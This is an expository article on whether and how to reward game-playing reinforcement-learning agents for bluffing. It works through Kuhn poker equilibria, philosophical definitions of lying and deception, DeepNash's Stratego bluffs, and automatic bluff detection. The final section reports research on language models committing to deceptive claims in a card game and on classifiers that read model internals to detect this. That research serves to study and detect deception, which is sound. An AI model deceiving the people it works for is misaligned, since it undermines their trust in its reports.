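# Reward design for bluffing and deception in game-playing agents

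## Hidden information, rewards and why winning players bluff

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts towards the actions that score well. Reward design is the choice of what that number should measure. The choice is awkward in poker and other games where players hold secret cards, because strong players bluff by betting with weak hands as if the hands were strong. A designer who wants a program that wins at poker can reward it only for the chips it wins and let it discover bluffing for itself. Alternatively, the designer can add rewards for bluffs, for lies or for false beliefs in its opponents, hoping that the program will pick up a habit of good players sooner.

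The *game reward* is the reward that the game's rules define, such as a win, a loss or the number of chips won. A *deception reward* is anything the designer adds to it for bluffing, lying or misleading.

Designers differ on how much to add to the game's own reward, sometimes within one piece of software. *BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026), a library of ten hidden-information games used to train programs, rewards players of Kuhn poker, a three-card game, only with their net chips at the end of the hand. In Bluff, another of its games, also known as Cheat, players discard cards face down, may lie about which cards they are, and may challenge each other's claims. Here the library gives points during play based on how challenges and cards turn out, so some points depend on whether a player caught a lie. The winner also gets a bonus at the end.

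Whether such extra points are a good idea depends on how bluffing helps a player win. Mathematicians had worked that out for small games by 1950.

### Learning from a reward

The *agent* is the program that learns. Its *policy* specifies which action to take in each situation, or the probability of taking each one. Probabilities matter in poker because a player who always does the same thing with the same card lets opponents infer the card.

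An agent usually collects rewards at several points in a game, and it tries to maximize their total, the *return*:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current move, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. The *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, and at γ = 1 every future reward counts in full. A poker hand lasts a few moves, so a designer can set γ = 1, which makes the return equal to the chips won. In a long game with γ = 0.99, a win a hundred moves away counts for about 37% of its full value, while a bonus for a bluff made now counts in full, so discounting alone can lead an agent to favour the bonus.

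The agent has no access to what the designer meant, so if the reward is for bluffs, bluffing is the task. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) says that the reward function defines the task and that its design determines the policy the agent ends up with. The claim about the policy is a little too strong, since training can also fall short of the best policy for the reward it uses.

### Secrets, equilibrium and exploitability

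Chess is a game of *perfect information* because both players see everything, while poker is a game of *hidden* (or imperfect) information because players can't see each other's cards. Hidden information is different from luck. Guazzini and Vilone (2009), in *The emergence of bluff in poker-like games*, give the example of Monopoly, which has dice but no secrets. Secret cards make a game much harder to solve, while dice add little difficulty because everyone sees the roll. When cards are secret, players must choose one strategy for all the situations they can't tell apart, and every action reveals something about the card they hold.

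Two-player poker is also *zero-sum*, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. The mathematician John von Neumann proved that in such games each side has a best strategy if it can randomize its choices. He presented the theorem in Göttingen in December 1926 and published it in 1928 (Siegfried, *A Beautiful Math*, 2006). Émile Borel had already found best strategies in some special cases but doubted that a general proof was possible.

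A pair of such strategies forms an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither player gains by changing only their own strategy. Each strategy guarantees its player at least a certain average result, called the *value* of the game for that player, against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy in advance. An equilibrium player may still win less from a bad opponent than a player who targets that opponent's particular mistakes.

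*Exploitability* measures how far a strategy falls short of this guarantee. It is the amount a best-responding opponent, one who knows the strategy and plays perfectly against it, can win beyond what equilibrium play allows. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. Reddi and colleagues report an exploitability of 0.4583 chips per hand for a player who picks every action in Kuhn poker at random. This is the average over the two seats, since a perfect opponent wins 0.5 chips per hand when the opponent acts first and about 0.417 when the opponent acts second.

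Most agents for these games learn by *self-play*, playing against copies or earlier versions of themselves. Self-play needs no human games, and the opponent improves along with the agent. A known weakness is that, in games with hidden information, the agent and its copy can cycle between strategies. If the agent bluffs a lot, its copy learns to call, which makes bluffing unprofitable. The agent then bluffs less, and calling becomes unprofitable too. Reddi and colleagues saw this in Kuhn poker with two standard learning algorithms, which comfortably beat random play but tended to oscillate. Both did better once the researchers also trained a network to imitate the agent's average behaviour over time, a technique called neural fictitious self-play.

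Another way to find an equilibrium is *counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR), which plays a game against itself many times. For every action at every decision, it keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current policy. This total is the action's "regret", and CFR then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regret. In a two-player zero-sum game, its average play over all the rounds approaches an equilibrium.

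### The first analyses of bluffing

Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern analyzed poker at length in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the founding book of game theory. They saw two motives for bluffing. A player may want to seem strong with a weak hand or weak with a strong one. Occasional bluffs serve the second purpose because opponents who have seen them will call the player's next big bet. *Bayesian Poker* (2013) quotes their phrase for the strategic purpose of bluffing, "to create uncertainty in [the] opponent's mind".

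Their model replaces cards with numbers. Each player puts in one chip and receives a random number between 0 and 1, the higher the better. The first player either bets a fixed amount or checks (declines to bet). After a check the players compare hands at once. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. With a bet of 2 chips, the size of the pot, the solution is:

- The first player bets with any hand above 7/9 and also with any hand below 1/9, and checks everything in between.
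- The second player calls with hands above 5/9 and folds the rest.

The first player then wins 1/9 of a chip per hand on average. The player bluffs with the worst hands, those below 1/9. Ferguson and Ferguson explain why in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*. A bluffer expects to lose whenever the opponent calls, so it hardly matters which weak hands the player bluffs with. The player checks the middling hands because a checked hand goes straight to a comparison with the opponent's, where its strength matters a lot.

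That conclusion depends on the rules. In Borel's 1938 version of the game, a player who does not bet forfeits the pot, so a weak hand is worth nothing unless the player bets it. Ferguson and Ferguson show that the player then does best to bluff with the better weak hands, which sometimes win when an opponent calls with a weak hand. The rule "always bluff below 1/9" also fails when the first player can choose among many bet sizes. Norman, in *Bluffing as a mixed strategy*, shows that von Neumann and Morgenstern's equilibrium no longer exists in that case, and finds one in which low hands bluff only with some probability.

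The price of a call determines how often the first player bluffs, which is just often enough to make a borderline call break even. In the solution above, hands worth betting make up 2/9 of the range and bluffs make up 1/9, so one bet in three is a bluff. A second player who calls risks 2 chips to win 4 (the pot and the bet), and so breaks even by winning one time in three.

### Kuhn poker

In 1950 the Princeton mathematician Harold Kuhn published a game small enough to solve completely by hand. Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, numbered his three cards 1, 2 and 3. Later writers call them Jack, Queen and King, with the King highest. The rules are short:

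- Each player puts in an ante of 1 chip and draws one card. The third card stays out of sight.
- The first player checks or bets 1 chip.
- After a bet, the second player folds and loses the ante, or calls, and the higher card wins 2 chips from the other player.
- After a check, the second player also checks, and the higher card wins 1 chip, or bets 1 chip. The first player then folds or calls on the same terms as above.

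On paper the first player has 27 complete plans of action and the second has 64. Most are silly. Nobody should call a bet with the Jack, which cannot win, or fold the King, which cannot lose. Betting the Queen is pointless as well, since an opponent with the Jack will fold and an opponent with the King will call. Five decisions remain in doubt, and each needs a probability:

- α, for the first player betting the Jack (a bluff);
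- k, for the first player betting the King;
- q, for the first player calling with the Queen, after checking and facing a bet;
- c, for the second player calling a bet with the Queen;
- b, for the second player betting the Jack after a check (also a bluff).

The equilibrium probabilities follow from the *principle of indifference*. A player who mixes two actions at equilibrium must get the same expected payoff from both, or else would drop the worse one. So each player's probabilities must make the other player indifferent between the actions that player mixes.

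When the second player holds the Queen and faces a bet, folding loses 1, while calling wins 2 against a Jack and loses 2 against a King. The first player is equally likely to have drawn either card and bets the Jack with probability α and the King with probability k, so a call earns 2(α − k)/(α + k) on average. To make calling and folding equal, this must be −1, which happens when k = 3α. The first player must therefore bet the King three times as often as the Jack, and since k cannot exceed 1, α cannot exceed 1/3.

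When the first player holds the Jack, checking loses 1. Betting loses 2 if the opponent has the King. If the opponent has the Queen, betting loses 2 with probability c and wins 1 otherwise, an average of 1 − 3c. The two cases are equally likely, so a bet earns ½(−2) + ½(1 − 3c) on average, which equals −1, the same as checking, when c = 1/3.

**The first player holds the Queen, has checked, and faces a bet.** The second player bets every King and a share b of Jacks. As when the second player holds the Queen, there must be three Kings for every Jack among the bets, so b = 1/3.

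**The second player holds the Jack after a check.** Checking loses 1. The first player holds either the Queen, which they always check, or the King, which they check with probability 1 − 3α. Betting therefore earns [(1 − 3q) − 2(1 − 3α)]/(2 − 3α) on average, which equals −1 when q = 1/3 + α.

With a King, the first player wins the same amount on average by betting or checking. Betting wins 1 from a Jack and an average of 4/3 from a Queen, which calls a third of the time, for an overall average of 7/6. Checking wins an average of 4/3 from a Jack, which bluffs a third of the time, and 1 from a Queen, also averaging 7/6. The first player can therefore bet a King as often as it likes, as long as it bluffs with a Jack in proportion.

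The result is a whole family of equilibria, one for each α between 0 and 1/3. The entries are the probabilities of betting or calling:

| Situation | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player, opening | α | 0 | 3α |
| First player, after checking and facing a bet | 0 | 1/3 + α | 1 |
| Second player, after a check | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Second player, facing a bet | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

The first player can choose among several equilibrium strategies, but the second player has only one and must follow it even when α = 0 and the first player never opens with a bet. If the second player called with the Queen less than a third of the time, the first player could profit by bluffing. If the second player called more often, the first player could profit by betting Kings.

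The first player averages −1 chip with the Jack, −1/3 with the Queen and 7/6 with the King. The first player gets each card a third of the time, so the value of the game is −1/18 chip per hand for the first player and +1/18 for the second.

Kuhn found the sign of that number remarkable because the first player has the advantage in von Neumann's model. He attributed the disadvantage in his own game to having to act first. A later extension of von Neumann's model supports this explanation. In *Uniform(0,1) Two-Person Poker Models*, Ferguson, Ferguson and Gawargy let the second player bet after a check, as in Kuhn poker, and the advantage passed to the second player.

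### Where the profit from a bluff turns up

Consider the two ways to play the Jack as first player. Checking loses 1 chip. Betting, against an equilibrium opponent, loses 2 to the King. Against the Queen it loses 2 a third of the time and wins 1 the rest, which averages out to nothing. Over both cards the bluff also loses 1 chip. At equilibrium, then, a bluff earns exactly what not bluffing earns. The same is true of the second player's bluff with the Jack after a check. (Ties like this are fragile, and even a tiny payment for bluffing will break them.)

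Winning players bluff because it gets their strong hands called more often. If the first player bets every King and never bluffs, an observant opponent learns that a bet means the King and folds every Queen. Betting the King then wins 1 chip, down from an average of 7/6 when the opponent sometimes called with the Queen. Even if the first player plays the Queen as well as possible, a best-responding opponent wins an average of 1/9 of a chip per hand, twice what the first player loses at equilibrium.

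Larger versions of the game work the same way. In the three-player version, which adds an Ace to the deck, *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) describes a player who bets only with an Ace or sometimes a King, and suggests occasionally betting a Jack as well, to make decisions harder for opponents who hold a Queen or King. The case for bluffing assumes that opponents notice betting patterns. Against weak players who do not, never bluffing may be correct, as the University of Alberta thesis chapter *Deception and Unpredictability* points out.

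Although bluffing and checking earn the same on average against an equilibrium opponent, the second player in Kuhn poker must bluff with exactly one Jack in three after a check to avoid being exploited. If the second player stops bluffing and changes nothing else, the first player can bet every King, fold the Queen to every bet, and now win 1/18 of a chip per hand. If the second player instead bluffs with every Jack, the first player can check every King, call every bet with the Queen, and win 1/6 of a chip per hand. Bluffing at the wrong rate hurts the second player only when the first player adjusts to it.

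The first player can play perfectly without ever bluffing. At α = 0, the player never bluffs and never makes an opening bet. At α = 1/3, the player bluffs with a third of the Jacks, which is one hand in nine, and bets every King. Both strategies lose 1/18 per hand to a perfect opponent, and both have an exploitability of zero. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a study of agents that learn to take advantage of weak play, uses the α = 1/3 version as its reference opponent, but the theory gives no reason to prefer it. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) says that the equilibria contain some elements of deceptive behaviour, though it is open to argument whether a bluff at a known rate deceives anyone.

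Counting bluffs is therefore a poor way to measure skill. Never bluffing can be part of perfect play for the first player but is a serious error for the second. A high enough count does indicate a mistake, since a first player in equilibrium bluffs with at most a third of their Jacks. But a player who bluffs the ideal amount can still lose chips needlessly by folding Kings.

How often a player should bluff also depends on the stakes. Kuhn kept the cards and the order of play the same and worked out the best strategies for different bet sizes. If the bet is smaller than the ante, the first player has a single best strategy, which includes bluffing at a fixed rate. If the bet is larger than the ante but less than double, only the second player should bluff. Once the bet reaches twice the ante, the first player never bluffs, the second player bets only with the King, and each player's expected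 winnings are zero.

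## What counts as a bluff, a lie and a deception in a game

Rewarding an agent for deceiving its opponents requires first deciding which moves count as deception, and researchers have often skipped that step. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) report in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that, in a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39% gave no formal definition of deception. The everyday words "bluff", "lie" and "deception" don't help much, because they overlap. A poker player who bluffs by betting with a Jack says nothing, while a Cheat player who calls a nine a five lies, and either may fail to deceive anyone.

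In most cases, we can tell a bluff, a lie and a deception apart by asking whether the player made a claim, whether the move misrepresented the player's position, and whether another player came to believe something false.

- A *lie* is an explicit claim about hidden information that the player knows to be false.
- A *bluff* is a move that represents the player's hidden position as other than it is. Usually this means betting with a weak hand.
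- *Deception* means causing another player to hold a false belief.
- *Concealment* means keeping information hidden without misrepresenting it.
- *Unpredictability* means choosing moves that other players can't forecast.

When a player in Cheat makes a false claim and the opponent believes it, the claim is a lie, a bluff and a deception. Other moves count as only one of the three.

### Lies

James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out four conditions for lying on the traditional view. A person must make a statement, believe it to be false, address it to someone else, and intend that person to believe it.

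A poker bet fails the first condition for lying, which is making a statement. A statement requires words or other signs with an agreed meaning, so a man who wears a police uniform without being a policeman may deceive people but does not lie to them. The same is true of a player who bets a Jack as if it were a King. If two players had agreed beforehand that a bet means "I hold the King", betting the Jack would be a lie.

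The economist Joel Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* (2020) defines a lie by whether the statement is false, regardless of the speaker's intention. In its model, a message has an accepted meaning, which is a set of possible situations, and the message is a lie if the true situation lies outside that set. If a player claims "two fives" and one of the cards is a nine, the claim is a lie whatever the player hoped to achieve. This definition suits game-playing programs, because a program with access to every card can check the claim without guessing at motives. Card players also know their own hands, so in practice a false claim is nearly always knowingly false.

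But players can't always avoid making a false claim. In a version of Cheat where every player must lay at least one card and name the required rank, a player holding 4, 4, 7, 9 and 11 has no truthful claim to make when the rank is five. The false claim is a lie by Sobel's definition, which doesn't require the player to have a choice. It is not a lie by the philosopher Alan Donagan's definition, which requires a lie to be freely made.

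Letting players lay no cards removes the problem. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, had language models (programs that generate text) play this version. They label a play deceptive if and only if at least one card laid does not match the announced rank. The player with no fives can stay honest by laying nothing, so the label always reflects a choice.

A false claim that nobody believes is still a lie, because lying does not require deceiving anyone. A child who says she has no homework has lied even if her mother knows better. Sobel discusses an example from the economist Vincent Crawford, in which one player announces a move before a two-move zero-sum game. At equilibrium the opponent ignores the announcement, since the player could say anything. The announcement may well be false, but it can't deceive an opponent whose beliefs don't depend on it.

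True statements can mislead, too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this a *palter*. In the card game Cheat, a player with a reputation for lying can palter by truthfully claiming to lay two fives and hoping for a challenge. An opponent who challenges has to pick up the pile. The true claim produced a false belief, so a program that checks only for false claims would miss the deception.

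### False claims that the rules allow

Players of Cheat expect each other to make false claims, so those claims may not be lies. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius thought that a lie violates the listener's right to judge freely, so nobody can lie to a person who has agreed to hear untruths. Choosing to play Cheat seems to be such an agreement.

The philosopher Thomas Carson reaches a similar result without appealing to rights. He holds that a speaker lies only in a setting where speaking amounts to guaranteeing the truth of what they say. Two hardened negotiators who each know that the other routinely misstates their limits give no such guarantee, so they are not lying. Roy Sorensen disagrees and calls the negotiator's falsehood a bald-faced lie.

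Carson objected to a rival definition of lying because it implied that a notoriously dishonest person could not lie to people who distrust them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Carson's own definition seems to have the same consequence. If so, hardly any claims made in the card game Cheat would be lies, because the players all distrust each other.

The plainer usage is better for reward design. A false claim in Cheat is a lie in Sobel's sense, which implies no blame. The players' consent may determine whether the lie was wrong, but it doesn't change what an agent learns from being rewarded for false claims. The dispute doesn't apply to ordinary poker bets, because they are not statements, but it does apply when a player holding a Jack says "I have the King".

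### What makes a belief false

Lying depends on what a player says, while deception requires someone else to have a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A player can deceive without making a statement, and a failed attempt is not deception.

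Starace and colleagues draw on a definition of deception that Francis Ward and colleagues proposed for AI systems in 2023. It also has three parts: one agent intentionally causes another to believe something, the belief is false, and the first agent does not hold it. Ward and colleagues infer beliefs and intentions from behaviour, so researchers can apply their definition to a program without settling whether it has a mind.

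The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception as a signal that leads a receiver to form a false belief and act on it in a way that benefits the sender. The definition does not require the sender to intend this.

These definitions differ on whether a player can deceive by accident. Suppose a poker player misreads a Jack as a King and bets it, and the opponent folds a Queen. The bet gave the opponent a false belief about the hand, but the player did not intend this. Many philosophers would say the player misled the opponent without deceiving them. In the survey's functional sense, it was deception because the false belief benefited the player.

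Learning agents constantly have accidents like this. An untrained agent that picks its actions at random bets half the time it holds a Jack. If deception requires intention, none of those bets is deceptive, and the designer has to decide when in training the same bet starts to count as deception.

There is a deeper difficulty with the word "false". Poker players seldom believe outright that an opponent has a particular card. They give it a probability, and a probability of 25% is not false in the way that "she has the King" is false. Sobel therefore compares the beliefs a message produces with the beliefs another available message would have produced. A message m is deceptive if there is an alternative n such that

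belief after m = p × (belief after n) + (1 − p) × (a belief that rules out the truth),

with p less than 1, provided that n leaves the truth some probability. In words, m adds some error to what the opponent would have believed after n. When only two hands are possible, this reduces to a simple check: would another move have led the opponent to give the true hand a higher probability?

### A bluff at a known rate

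Kuhn poker makes a good test because each of its equilibria sets an exact bluffing rate for both players. In one equilibrium, the first player bets with a Jack one time in three and with a King every time. If the second player knows this, they can use Bayes's rule to work out from the first player's move how likely it is that the first player holds the Jack. The rule multiplies the old probability of each hand by how often the observer thinks the other player makes that move with it, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) uses the same rule to model a listener.

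| Second player's card | Chance of a Jack before any move | After a bet | After a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| King | 1/2 | 1 | 2/5 |

The first player bets a third of the time with the Jack and always with the King, so when the second player holds the Queen, one bet in four is a bluff. Betting the Jack lowers the probability that the second player assigns to the Jack from 1/2 to 1/4, while a check would have raised it to 1. The bluff is deceptive by Sobel's definition, even though the second player knows exactly how often the first player bluffs.

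The same bet does not deceive an opponent who holds the King. That opponent knows the first player must have the Jack or the Queen, and the first player never bets the Queen, so a bet reveals the Jack. Checking is the deceptive move in this case. A player who bets the Jack faces the Queen and the King equally often, so half of these bluffs reveal the bluffer's exact card.

Other economists reject the idea that an equilibrium bluff creates a false belief. Sobel quotes Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, who count a belief as false only if it conflicts with the prior information and the strategies in use. On their view, the player with the Queen who estimates a 25% chance of a Jack has made no mistake, because the bettor holds a Jack one time in four.

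Both sides are describing the same numbers. When the first player bluffs and the second player holds the Queen, the bet moves the second player's belief away from the truth in that hand. Over many hands with the Queen, however, the probability that the second player gives to the first player's actual card rises from 1/2 before the opening move to an average of 3/4 after it. Bluffing reduces how much the second player learns from the betting, but not to zero. Whether the first player deceives therefore depends on whether one scores single moves or the whole strategy.

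Whether an opponent forms a false belief also depends on what they expect. The listener in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue* trusts stated facts almost completely. A poker player who trusted bets as much would assume that players bet only with a King, so after a bluff they would see almost no chance that the bettor held the Jack.

### Weak pieces and strong pieces

A player can also misrepresent a strong position as a weak one, which poker players call slow-playing or sandbagging. Checking a King is an example. In another equilibrium, the first player bets a Jack one time in six and a King half the time. An opponent holding the Queen then assigns the King a probability of 3/8 after a check, compared with 3/4 after a bet.

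Sobel's definition of a bluff is narrower than the everyday one. The move must deceive, and it must be one the player would not choose if the opponent could see the player's hand. Betting a Jack in Kuhn poker qualifies, because an opponent who could see the card would call, and the player would lose 2 chips instead of the 1 lost by checking. Checking a King deceives but does not qualify, because with the King face up the player wins 1 chip whether they bet or check. In games with more betting, hiding a strong hand can also qualify, because it can earn more than showing it.

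Stratego offers clearer examples. It is a board game in which each side has 40 pieces, and players see where the opponent's pieces are but not what they are. When two pieces meet, the players reveal them and the weaker one leaves the board. The strongest movable piece is the 10, but the lowly Spy captures it if the Spy attacks first. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent called DeepNash that learned the game by self-play and won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players. They describe three of its bluffs:

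- In a *positive bluff*, a piece passes for something stronger. DeepNash chased the opponent's 8 with an unrevealed Scout, a mere 2. The opponent took it for the 10, brought up the Spy to capture it, and lost the Spy.
- In a *negative bluff*, a piece passes for something weaker. DeepNash moved its unrevealed 10, and the opponent, guessing that this was a weaker piece putting on a show, attacked with an 8 and lost it.
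- In a third match DeepNash moved a Scout near the opponent's 10, as a player might move a Spy. A few moves later the ruse helped it to capture a 5.

None of these moves involves a claim, so none is a lie. The chase with the Scout misrepresents the piece and causes a false belief, so it is both a bluff and a deception.

The negative bluff is harder to classify. According to the researchers, the opponent took the 10's movement for a positive bluff. The piece may have moved just as a 10 would be expected to, and the opponent may have been misled by their own suspicion. In a similar old joke, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller truthfully says he is going to Pinsk, and his distrustful friend accuses him of saying so to make Minsk seem likelier. The friend isn't fooled, but if he had been, he would have held a false belief even though the traveller told the truth.

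Perolat and colleagues say that they use words such as "deception" because a human observer would naturally describe DeepNash's play that way. DeepNash has no explicit model of what its opponent believes, and it would be a stretch to conclude from these moves alone that it intended to create a false belief.

### Hiding and being hard to read

DeepNash also concealed information. In one match it could have captured a 6 with its 9 but did not consider the move. The researchers think this was probably because the capture would have revealed the 9. This kept the piece's rank hidden without requiring the opponent to believe anything false about it.

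Philosophers disagree about whether keeping someone ignorant is a form of deception. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan thought it could be, and gave the example of a person who hides part of the newspaper so that someone else won't learn of an earthquake. They called this "negative" deception. The usual reply is that not knowing something differs from being wrong about it. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of AI agents that use software tools, takes a middle position. It counts an omission as deception only if the agent knew the missing fact, the fact matters, and leaving it out in that context gives the user a false understanding.

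That works well for an assistant reporting on a job, because the user expects to hear about failures. It works less well for poker, where nobody expects an opponent to show their cards. A player who folds face down has hidden something that matters, but under the rules the opponent has no reason to infer anything from that.

A player can be unpredictable without giving the opponent a false belief. DeepNash can produce billions of different starting layouts, so opponents can't learn where its flag will be. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, each player does best to choose heads or tails at random, and the opponent correctly believes that the chances are even. Bluffing in poker usually involves randomness too, which keeps the bluffing rate right, but the misrepresentation comes from betting with a weak card.

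### Deception as a gain over an announced strategy

Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, use randomness to decide what counts as deception and base a measure of deception on that distinction. They study two players over many rounds, where one chooses moves by counting the other's past moves, in effect believing that past frequencies predict the next move. A pool shark exploits that kind of belief by playing badly until somebody agrees to play for money.

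Their standard of honesty is a fixed mixed strategy that everybody knows, for example "I will play each move half the time". Their baseline is the best payoff a player can get by announcing such a strategy to an opponent who responds perfectly to it. They call anything more that a player can earn with a well-chosen sequence of moves the *deception bonus*. The name is unfortunate here because the bonus is a difference between two payoffs in the game itself, not a reward that a designer adds for deception.

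In one of their games, the gain can be large even though no single round is worth more than 1 point. The player chooses a or b, and the opponent chooses a, b or c. The player loses 1 point to the opponent if they choose the same letter, and wins 1 point from the opponent if one chooses a and the other b. If the opponent chooses c, the player gets nothing and the opponent gets δ, an amount so small that it adds up to less than 1 point over the whole game.

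Before each round, the opponent works out how much each of its three moves would have earned against everything the player has done so far, and picks the highest. If there is a tie, it picks the earliest letter. The player simply alternates b and a:

| Round | Player | Opponent | Player earns | What a, b and c would have earned the opponent so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | 1 | −1, 1, δ |
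| 2 | a | b | 1 | 0, 0, 2δ |
| 3 | b | c | 0 | −1, 1, 3δ |
| 4 | a | b | 1 | 0, 0, 4δ |
| 5 | b | c | 0 | −1, 1, 5δ |

The opponent starts with a because all its totals are zero. After the player's first b, the opponent plays b to match another b, but the player plays a and wins. The totals for a and b are now both zero, so c looks slightly better to the opponent. The player's next b earns nothing but makes b look best again, and the cycle repeats. The player earns 1 point in the first round and 1 in every even round, which is T/2 + 1 points over an even number of rounds T, or 51 points in 100 rounds.

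An announced strategy can't do better than zero. Suppose the player announces that it will play a with probability x. If x is noticeably above one half, the opponent plays a and the player loses 2x − 1 per round on average. If x is noticeably below one half, the opponent plays b and the player loses 1 − 2x on average. If x is close to one half, the opponent plays c for a tiny sure gain and the player gets nothing. The deception bonus is therefore the whole 51 points.

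The alternating player uses each move half the time, as in the best announcement. All the profit comes from the order of the moves, which the opponent ignores. An opponent who spotted the alternation would match every move and win every round.

However, luring an opponent sometimes earns barely more than being open. In another game from the same paper, the player earns nothing from action *a*. Action *b* earns 1 if the opponent plays *a* and a large amount B if the opponent plays *b*. The opponent does best by playing *b* against *a* and *a* against *b*. By alternating *a* and *b*, the player baits the opponent and collects B every second round. But a player who announces that it will play *a* in slightly more than half of the rounds also gets the opponent to play *b*, and earns just under B/2 per round. With B = 10, both methods earn about 5 points a round.

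This measure leaves out bluffing, the best-known form of deception in games. A Kuhn poker player who bets with a Jack one time in three could announce that rate without losing anything to a perfect opponent. Ahmadi and colleagues' definition does not count this player, or any other equilibrium bluffer in two-player poker, as deceptive.

They deliberately treat randomizing as unpredictability rather than deception, because in many zero-sum games only a randomized strategy is safe, and a player who openly announced their exact next move would lose. They reserve "deception" for setting up an expectation over time and then exploiting it.

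The reason is a good one for Ahmadi and colleagues' games, which have no secret cards. An opponent there can be wrong only about what the player will do next, and a truthful announcement gives the right odds. Poker players can be wrong about both the other player's strategy and the other player's card. Announcing the bluffing rate corrects mistakes about the strategy, but when a player bluffs with a Jack, an opponent holding a Queen still thinks there is only a 25% chance that the card is a Jack. Sobel's definition covers mistakes about the card, while Ahmadi and colleagues' measure covers mistakes about the strategy.

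Both can occur in Kuhn poker. Suppose the first player bets only with Kings for a hundred hands, until the opponent learns to fold every Queen, and then starts betting with Jacks as well. Betting with a Jack now loses 2 chips against a King and wins 1 against a Queen, for an average loss of half a chip, while checking loses 1 chip. The bet therefore saves half a chip on average until the opponent notices the change.

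### What a reward would pay for

A designer can turn each definition into a reward, and these rewards apply to different moves. The simplest is an *attempt bonus*, which rewards the agent whenever it makes a move the program labels a bluff. A *success bonus* rewards the agent only if the bluff works, for example if the opponent folds. A *belief bonus* rewards moving the opponent's estimated belief away from the truth. A designer could also reward only lies, but this would have no effect in a poker game without talk.

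In the following table, a false belief means that the opponent gives the truth a lower probability than before the move.

| Move | Payment for lies | Attempt bonus | Belief bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting a Jack into a Queen at the equilibrium rate | No | Yes | Yes |
| Betting a Jack into a King at the equilibrium rate | No | Yes | No |
| Betting a Jack into a Queen by mistake | No | Yes | Yes |
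| DeepNash's Scout taken for a 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepNash's 10 taken for a weaker piece | No | Debatable | Yes |
| A forced false claim in Cheat | Yes | Yes | If believed |
| A true claim in Cheat that the opponent comes to doubt | No | No | Yes |
| A false claim in Cheat that nobody believes | Yes | Yes | No |

In the card game Cheat, players must sometimes make false claims because they don't hold the required cards, so rewarding lies partly rewards the agent for being dealt the wrong cards. A bonus for attempting a bluff also rewards bluffs that reveal that the agent is bluffing.

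A success bonus would not reliably solve that problem, because a fold is poor evidence of a false belief. At equilibrium, a player with a Queen folds to a bet two-thirds of the time and calls one-third of the time, with the same beliefs in both cases. Whether the agent earned the bonus would then depend on the opponent's randomizing.

A bonus for lowering the probability that the opponent assigns to the truth comes closest to the ordinary meaning of deception, but its size depends on the baseline. At one point per unit of probability, the bluff into a Queen earns 0.25 points if the baseline is the opponent's estimate before the bet, and 0.75 points if it is the estimate the opponent would have held after a check.

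Rewarding concealment or unpredictability would also encourage play that need not involve deliberate misrepresentation. In Kuhn poker, a first player who checks every hand reveals nothing about their card with the opening move, and one who decides by tossing a coin is impossible to predict.

The gain that Ahmadi and colleagues measure needs no separate reward. The 51 points in their game are ordinary winnings, so training on the game reward alone already gives an agent an incentive to find the alternating trick. Adding a reward for the trick would count the same points twice.

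## How a program detects a bluff and decides that it worked

An agent plays thousands or millions of hands in training, so a designer who rewards it for bluffing needs a rule or model, called the *bluff detector*, to label the bluffs automatically. If the designer adds a bonus for successful bluffs, the program must also test whether each bluff worked. Both tasks are easy in Cheat, where the program can check what players claim, and much harder in poker.

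### Checking a claim against the cards

Any computer version of Cheat contains a bluff detector, because the program needs one to settle challenges. The version in *“Bluff” with AI* (Philip, 2017) has a function that compares the cards a player has just laid with the rank due that turn and returns "true" if the player cheated. A designer can label every play exactly, with almost no extra computation, by running this function after each turn, whether or not the play was challenged.

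In Cheat, as in poker, bluffing more often doesn't mean playing better. When four of Philip's computer agents with different strategies played each other, the agent whose strategy was to lay the right cards won the most games.

Merrill and Srivastava used exact labels to study when a language model commits to a false claim. They cut off the model's written reasoning after a given sentence, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how many endings were deceptive. If one sentence raised that share by more than 30 percentage points, they called it a commitment point. In their version of Cheat, between 26% and 44% of the reasoning traces that ended in a false claim had such a point, depending on the model. On average it came between 55% and 73% of the way through. Presumably, in the other traces, deception became more likely in smaller steps or was likely from the start. The researchers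 kept equal numbers of honest and deceptive traces, so these figures don't measure how often the models bluff.

They also tried to predict commitment points without looking at the cards. They trained classifiers on four of their five settings, which included a car sale and a job negotiation, and tested them on the fifth. Classifiers given only the words scored at most 0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Classifiers that combined several kinds of data from inside the model scored between 0.70 and 0.76, which makes them useful where nobody can check the facts but far less accurate than comparing a claim with the cards.

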